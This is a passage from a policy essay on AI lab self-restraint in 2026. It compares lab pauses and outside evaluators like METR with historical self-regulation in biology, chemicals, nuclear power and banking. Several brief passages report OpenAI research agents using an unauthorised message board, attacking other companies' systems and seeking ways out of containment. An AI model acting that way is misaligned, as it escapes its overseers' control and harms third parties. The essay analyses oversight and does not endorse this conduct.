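Both companies also kept selling their existing models, so none of these episodes tested whether a lab would give up a large part of its current income. Critics can reasonably question pauses that leave the business untouched, but there is a fairly good defense of OpenAI's. The danger came from agents in research systems that had weaker protections than customers' versions, so taking ChatGPT offline would not have fixed it.

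The exemptions for safety research are easier to defend. A lab that stopped safety work along with everything else would be no better prepared when it restarted, which is why OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its secure environments first. But if the company defines an exemption and nobody else reviews it, the exemption could grow without outsiders noticing.

### Rules, incidents and choices

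Only OpenAI's treatment of Astra clearly followed a written rule about a dangerous ability. OpenAI applied that rule to its most valuable model before it was certain that it had to. That counts against Yudkowsky's claim that labs abandon safety promises when keeping them requires a large sacrifice, although OpenAI gave up little because the chips could do other work. It also suggests that a threshold can influence a lab even when the evidence is uncertain, which Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds might lead us to doubt. Meeting the Critical standard took OpenAI weeks, whereas Karnofsky expected that meeting Anthropic's highest security standard would take years.

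Incidents led to OpenAI's two broader pauses and apparently to Anthropic's summer one. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its current framework, which was not written mainly for runaway test agents. These pauses interrupted more work than the Astra rule did. But such a pause starts only after someone notices a failure, and in July other companies' systems had already been damaged by then. OpenAI reacted far more strongly to a single question put to a chatbot in September than it had to agents using an unauthorised message board in June. The July attack had evidently changed what it would tolerate. Nobody knows how long that change will last if the next few alarms turn out to be harmless.

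Anthropic's November delay was voluntary, since its policy did not require it to slow down even after it had reached its threshold for AI research. The delay supports Anthropic's argument that a lab can restrain itself without being bound to do so. The same freedom also lets Anthropic decide in January that it has made enough progress, and outsiders who disagree will not be able to say that it broke a promise.

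The 14-day wait may last longer because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Staff can plan around it, and an embedded evaluator could check the dates in Anthropic's records. But Anthropic made the rule and can change it, and the rule will be hardest to keep when a rival has just released a better model and Anthropic's new one could help it catch up.

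## What self-restraint in other fields shows

Nobody can yet tell whether the pauses of 2026 will become a habit. But scientists and companies in other fields have made similar promises, and historians and economists have studied what followed some of the older ones.

| Case | Who held back | What they gave up | Who could defect | What backed the promise | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
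| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists | Two types of experiment, for months | Any well-equipped laboratory | Colleagues' opinion, then research funding | Work resumed under national guidelines |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Flu researchers | One line of experiments, for a year | Laboratories that had not signed | Funding and fear of a government ban | Work resumed in some countries |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | US chemical companies | Money and effort to reduce pollution and accidents | Any member | Peer pressure | It continues, with outside certification since 2005 |
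| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | US nuclear companies | Privacy and some control over their plants | Any company that neglected safety | Peers, an insurer and a regulator | It continues |

Four cases are too few to establish a general law, and they differ from each other in many ways. They are also famous partly because they were unusual. There are few similar cases to add, at least in biology. When the flu researchers stopped work, Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, knew of only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, over recombinant DNA.

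### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1973 biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and copy the combined DNA inside bacteria. The bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing genes.

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They conceded that they had little evidence of danger and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had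 helped invent the technique, so they were accepting the same limits they asked of others.

The letter's signatories also planned how the pause would end. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to have a committee study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) reports that everyone observed it, as does the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Since there were no inspectors, this can only mean that no breach came to light. But most scientists would have had little reason to cheat, because they win credit by publishing, and a paper describing a deferred experiment would have exposed them.

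In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, remained deferred because no existing laboratory could contain them well enough.

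NIH issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. It paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Between 1976 and 1979 members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, and none passed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, federal agencies made the few private laboratories follow the guidelines too. Time's *Doomsday*, written while Congress was still considering legislation, describes industry laboratories as previously unregulated, so they may have had more freedom at first.

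Competition soon led to a breach. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, had used a piece of DNA before NIH certified it. The researchers said they had destroyed the material and started again with an approved version.

NIH eased its rules for *E. coli* in January 1979, after several years without harmful effects. Good luck can mislead people, as it misled NASA's managers, but biologists had also tested the danger directly. In one experiment, they gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice almost never became infected. NIH loosened its requirements because it had learned that the work was safer than people had feared, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI added their escape clauses because rivals might be less careful.

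*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the early NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. This is partly right, since scientists did much of the work of writing the rules and Congress never passed a law. But compliance depended on goodwill alone for less than two years. After that, a scientist who broke the rules could lose a grant.

### The flu researchers' pause

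In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. That December the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported.

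A month later the researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The announcement had 39 signatories from around the world, according to Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012). They agreed to stop making H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, and to stop experiments with live viruses already shown to spread more easily between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison press release *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). They could continue other flu research.

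CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier acknowledged he and his colleagues had worried that a government might stop the work. The researchers may therefore have been giving up something they expected to lose anyway, though that doesn't make the pause insincere. The US government had also paid for both studies.

Sixty days turned out to be far too short for governments to review safety and security, so the researchers extended the pause. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with official approval should start again because the work was essential for preparing for a pandemic. Governments still disagreed about how to do the research safely. Fouchier and colleagues note that Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of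 the second-highest level of containment, while Canada's public health agency required the highest.

The researchers ended the pause in January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote that they had met the pause's aims "in some countries". They told laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories elsewhere, to wait for the US government's decision.

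The researchers did well to keep their pause going for about six times as long as they had first offered, but they decided for themselves when to end it, before governments had agreed on the precautions. The pause allowed time for discussion but did not settle it. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government halted new funding for experiments that might make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It lifted that halt in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such proposals.

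### Responsible Care

Economists know more about the US chemical industry's promises because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, began a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. Most of them did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company had a reason to want the others to behave better.

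Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 practices, but each chose its own targets. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", let companies assess their own progress and had never expelled anyone for falling short.

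King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 did by 1996. For each plant, they added up emissions of 246 chemicals, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. The weight was 1 divided by the smallest spill of that chemical, in pounds, that a company had to report. A plant that released 10 pounds of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold and 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold would score 10 + 1 = 11.

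Large plants tend to emit more, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what each plant would normally emit in a given year for its size and industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that amount. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small, about a tenth of the typical variation in companies' yearly improvement. King and Lenox also looked at total emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members but by only about 2 at members.

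When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, members' slower progress relative to their sectors was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this test could have missed a real difference. Members may also have seemed slower because they reported their emissions more accurately or had made the easy improvements earlier. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed members up than that it slowed them down.

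They blame the lack of sanctions. A company could join, share in the group's better reputation and make little effort, because outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one. Membership might protect a polluter, who could cite the codes after an accident as proof of good intentions. The association could do little about this, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

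The industry disagreed, saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The reply answered one of King and Lenox's complaints but didn't show that the original programme had reduced pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later studied 3,278 plants in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

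The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. Their main estimate, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), is that Responsible Care cut the chance of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Companies seem to have kept the part of the promise that also protected them, probably because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution.

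The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but the results have been disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no clear effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 plants, found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers may have been checking whether companies had the right procedures, and having them doesn't necessarily reduce pollution.

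### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards across the industry. Joseph Rees, who conducted more than a hundred interviews for his history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards. His title refers to the risk that another accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all the companies.

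INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work and know which shortcuts to look for. INPO then grades the plant and reports privately to its owner. It has also shown the grades to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so those whose plants did badly had to face peers who knew it. Poor grades can also raise an owner's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting rates.

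INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to shut down. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" when explaining why nuclear companies did better than chemical ones. INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Even so, INPO could be slow to get results. The *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records that INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. The following year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly criticised the company's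 senior managers, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988. Peer pressure had not fixed the plant in more than two years, but together with the shutdown it helped to remove the people in charge.

A regulator can also come to rely too much on the industry's own inspectors. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If that was true, INPO's success may have weakened the threat that helped make INPO work.

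It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with companies outside it, but every American nuclear company belonged to INPO. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees's account is persuasive about how the companies influenced each other, but it can't separate their influence from the regulator's.

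### What helped restraint last

All four groups had a shared reputation to protect, so that alone cannot explain why some did better than others. The clearest difference is between Responsible Care, where chemical companies that neglected their promises faced little more than embarrassment, and INPO, where a nuclear company could lose the use of a plant. NIH's power to cut off grants had a similar effect on biologists. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which summarises King's research, also concludes that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation.

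Judging by the results of certification in the chemical industry, the checks don't seem to be enough without the pressure. Pressure without good information would not work well either, because a regulator can't punish a failure it doesn't know about. INPO's inspectors knew the work well enough to find problems, and the NRC had the authority to act on them.

Restraint was also easier to sustain when researchers could meet the conditions for resuming work. Biologists needed a meeting, better laboratory habits and weaker bacteria, all of which they could provide within months or a few years. The flu researchers had a harder time because ending their pause depended on several governments agreeing about containment. Karnofsky noticed the same difference between achievable and unachievable safeguards at Anthropic.

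Competition matters too, although the four cases show this less clearly. Unlike chemical companies, most nuclear companies in the 1980s sold electricity at regulated prices to customers who could not switch to another supplier. A nuclear company that shut a reactor for repairs lost money but not customers, and it could share what it had learned without helping a competitor.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

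The small number of frontier labs should make restraint easier. There are fewer of them than there were nuclear companies in the 1980s, and far fewer than there are chemical companies, so each can watch the others more closely. But the American nuclear companies all answered to one regulator, while the frontier labs are in several countries.

The commercial stakes are much higher for AI labs than they were for the biologists. A lab that delays a model risks losing customers to a rival. In 2004, Berg doubted that another meeting like Asilomar could settle newer disputes in biology, partly because economic self-interest had become so common.

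A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have had to publish the experiment to get credit for it. An AI lab can also benefit from work it keeps secret, such as a model it uses only for its own research. The moratorium is therefore weak evidence of whether AI labs would keep a similar promise without inspection.

The biologists also had more time. Seven months passed between their letter and the Asilomar meeting, and another sixteen before NIH issued its guidelines. If rules for AI took equally long to write, labs would have released several new models by the time they were issued. INPO's two-year inspection cycle would also be too slow for AI, although an embedded evaluator could work much faster.

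*The Asilomar Conference*, a case study that looks for lessons for AI, examines how concrete the danger was before people became concerned. The biologists stopped work because of a hazard nobody had seen, which is encouraging because it suggests that AI labs would not need proof of a catastrophe before they agreed to hold back. But the biologists could then test how dangerous their bacteria were, and within a few years most of them accepted the results, while AI labs' tests have rarely been so conclusive.

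AI is also harder to contain. Biologists could breed bacteria that almost never survived outside the laboratory. Unlike those bacteria, OpenAI's agents looked for ways out, first in the July attack and again in September, when the company asked them to try.

Frontier labs also have no funder like NIH, which paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its money. They get their money from customers and investors, who usually want the next model sooner.

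## Outside evaluators and what makes them independent

Frontier labs have begun to let outsiders inspect their work, as nuclear companies do, but the labs still set most of the terms.

### The five steps of an assessment

An outside assessment has five steps. Someone selects the assessor, someone pays, the assessor examines the evidence and publishes the findings, and someone must act if the findings are bad. A company that controls any of these steps can make the assessment useless, often without breaking a rule.

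A company that selects its own assessor can choose a lenient one, which gives assessors who want more work a reason to be lenient. Being paid by the company creates a similar incentive. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen about twice the audit fee. Enron went bankrupt the next year, and investors learned that it had hidden large debts.

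Even an assessor with no reason to be lenient can judge only what the lab shows it. A lab could share its test results but withhold the internal debate about what they meant. If the lab has to approve the assessor's report, it can remove the worst findings or delay the report until the model has been on sale for months. Heavy redaction can do almost as much damage, because readers may see a conclusion without the evidence for it. And if the assessor does publish everything, the lab can still carry on as before. INPO's inspectors reported the decline at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant more than two years before the regulator shut it.

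Doing one step well does little to make up for doing another badly. If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, a serious problem would lead to a remedy only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

### The auditing experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence about selection and payment comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid the private firm that measured its pollution and reported the results to the state regulator.

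For two years the researchers and the regulator ran a different system at 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them all the same fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers then repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants kept the old system, but engineers re-measured pollution at some of them for comparison.

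Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the actual pollution level. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only at the plants where the new rules had changed their incentives.

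Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution varied between plants), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator could close them and tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the re-checks or the central pool. Chimneys are also easier to audit than AI models. A second engineer can repeat a smoke measurement with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. And random assignment needs many qualified auditors, but very few organisations can assess a frontier lab.

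### Examiners who work inside banks

Dario Amodei prefers a different model, embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that this model has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among the employees. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two American bank regulators, keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. A bank can change its investments in a day, so an annual visit would miss a lot. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own scheme, that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider and that on-site examiners can narrow that gap.

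But examiners who spend every day with a bank's staff may start to see things as the bank does. They depend on those staff for information, and some hope to work for a bank later. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what went wrong in its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed the New York Fed's staff for his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) and found that they were afraid to speak up, weakened their findings to reach consensus, and deferred too much to the banks. One employee described watching the examiners stationed at a bank and said that within three weeks "I saw the capture set in", meaning that they had begun to take the bank's side.

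Beim's evidence is opinions people gave after a disaster, when everyone was looking for a cause. A later, disputed case suggests that the problem was real. Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. She had secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed denied her account, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit.

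Examiners can also miss problems without being captured. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 from the Comptroller's office were stationed at the bank at the time.

Close supervision still seems better than lighter supervision. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors because of their size rank within their Federal Reserve district. The banks that received more attention made less risky loans, had steadier results and grew no more slowly. All three economists worked at the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer, but their comparison is much stronger evidence than a few interviews. It can't show whether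 examiners do better work when they sit inside the bank, though, because it only measures the amount of supervision.

Bank regulators try to prevent capture by moving examiners to another bank every few years. AI labs may find this kind of rotation hard to accept because their biggest worry is leaked secrets, and an evaluator who moves to another lab takes knowledge of the first lab's secrets along.

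### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI, which made the same pledge within days, promised "editorial independence".

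*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that, in negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text but normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

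Anthropic published its terms a week later. Six METR employees now have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

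Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and by October only METR had reached the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

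The labs have some good reasons to limit access. Details of their security or of dangerous abilities could help criminals, and training details could help competitors. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Evaluators can also be targets for theft. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

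These reasons justify secrecy about many technical details, but some of those details can also be evidence that a model is dangerous. For example, the way a lab trains a model affects both how competitive the model is and whether it learns to cheat. If the lab alone decides what to keep secret, it can withhold damaging evidence by claiming that the details are too valuable to share.

METR proposed three protections the day before Anthropic announced its terms: private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews may matter most, because an employee will probably say less with a manager in the room. By contrast, one idea in the negotiations would have had lab employees watch the evaluators at work. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for broad access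 and for protection from retaliation by the companies.

### What METR learned in eleven weeks

METR's most detailed study of a lab began before Amodei made his promise and is separate from the embedded team's work. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to excerpts that thezvi reprints, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, staff surveys and a forecast for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

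Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this speed-up met with METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR could hardly have understood so much unfamiliar material in eleven weeks without them, but this meant relying on employees of the company it was assessing.

METR weighed the 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores against the interviews and other internal evidence, and judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

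Anthropic's published report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, which nobody outside the company could have measured without access.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if progress had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive, because they had answered with little effort. Even if each employee did work 12 times as fast, the company would not, since employees still have to wait for experiments and for each other.

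The benchmarks cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But further automation could speed up research beyond METR's estimate. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements.

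Outsiders can't settle those disagreements, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say when they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

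Anthropic's argument that this evidence would help other labs go faster is plausible, since a list of whatever had doubled its progress would be very useful to a competitor. Anthropic also let METR publish an embarrassing finding two weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version of the August Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a criticism that only someone with access to the private version could have made.

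### When a Risk Report needs an outside review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires much less outside scrutiny than METR has provided. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 made an independent review of a Risk Report compulsory only if two conditions applied together:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the balance of power.
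- Anthropic considers the public version of the report "significantly redacted".

A report needs outside review only if it covers an extremely powerful model and has significant redactions, so a heavily redacted report on a slightly weaker model needs none. Anthropic also judges whether the redactions are significant. The reviewer has to assess, among other things, whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions.

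A third party also checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This can catch a missed deadline, but a company can follow every procedure and still misjudge a danger. Certification in the chemical industry may have had the same weakness.

Anthropic says broader outside review is not yet feasible because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. This is a good point, since a new organisation can hardly hire specialists without knowing that any lab will give them access.

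Anthropic has already gone well beyond what its own rule requires. METR reviewed one section of the February 2026 Risk Report and two sections of the August one, and SecureBio reviewed the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons. In May, METR (2026) found that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

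Anthropic had also based much of that section on unpublished evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. METR gave an independent opinion of Anthropic's argument, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the public report.

### How independent are the labs' evaluators?

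The table sets METR's two arrangements with Anthropic beside Gujarat's reformed audits and American bank supervision.

| Step | Gujarat's reformed audits | Bank examiners | METR's autumn review | METR's embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | Random assignment | The regulator | Anthropic invited METR | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The regulator, partly from compulsory fees | METR's donors | METR's donors |
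| What can it see? | The plant's pollution | Almost anything, by law | Most of what it asked for | Most internal material, with three exceptions |
| What can it publish? | It reports to the regulator | Very little | Its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public evidence | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| What must follow a bad finding? | The regulator can penalise or close the plant | The regulator can order changes | Nothing | Nothing |

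Unlike bank examiners, who usually have to keep their findings confidential, METR's evaluators can tell the public a great deal. But they can't force Anthropic to do anything, whereas the examiners' agency can force a bank to act. Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the comparison with banks is imperfect.

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which is a weakness. METR's verdict in May shows that an evaluator can be blunt about the company that gave it access. Anthropic would also attract a lot of suspicion if it replaced METR after a harsh report. But that protection depends on METR's reputation, and a lab could drop a less well-known evaluator without anyone noticing.

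METR has gone further than most auditors in refusing payment. Its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and in August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Labs do give it free use of their models and, more importantly, access that donors cannot buy. METR would have little to study if the labs shut it out, so it could be financially independent and still have a reason to stay on good terms with them. A commercial firm such as Faculty could depend on labs for both money and access, and a central pool like Gujarat's would help such firms.

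Six people are also very few for a company with about 5,300 employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His firm sells security services, but the comparison with banks supports him, since more than a hundred examiners did not prevent JPMorgan's losses. A small team can still do good work on a narrow question, as METR did in its study of Anthropic's progress, but it is much less likely to notice a problem that nobody has told it to look for.

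Anthropic's publication terms improved a lot between the two arrangements, at least on paper, but nobody will know how narrow its redaction categories are until METR wants to publish something that Anthropic badly wants to keep private. OpenAI has been more intrusive in at least one case. It changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, though the investigators said their main conclusions survived.

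The last step is the weakest, because neither arrangement with METR requires Anthropic to change anything after a bad finding. Publicity may have helped push Anthropic to act in November, since it declared its threshold for AI research met and delayed its next model soon after METR's study came out. But Amodei did not present the delay as a response to METR, and Anthropic could have ignored the findings without breaking its policy.

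Anthropic could change this without waiting for a law. It could promise to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, or to delay a model's release until the evaluators had finished assessing it. The embedded team could easily check whether Anthropic kept either promise. The second would also give six outsiders some control over Anthropic's release dates, which is probably why no lab has offered it.

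## Turning voluntary commitments into law

Only a public authority can make a lab respond to an evaluator's damning report. American states have so far required each large frontier lab to publish a safety framework, rather than writing detailed safety rules themselves. They can fine a lab that doesn't follow its own framework.

This approach suits legislators, who can't know which tests or safeguards next year's models will need. The lab writes the technical details and keeps them up to date, and the state threatens penalties if the lab doesn't comply. In June 2025, Dario Amodei gave another reason for legislation, arguing that companies may become less willing to disclose their safety practices as their models become more powerful (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

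### California's SB 53

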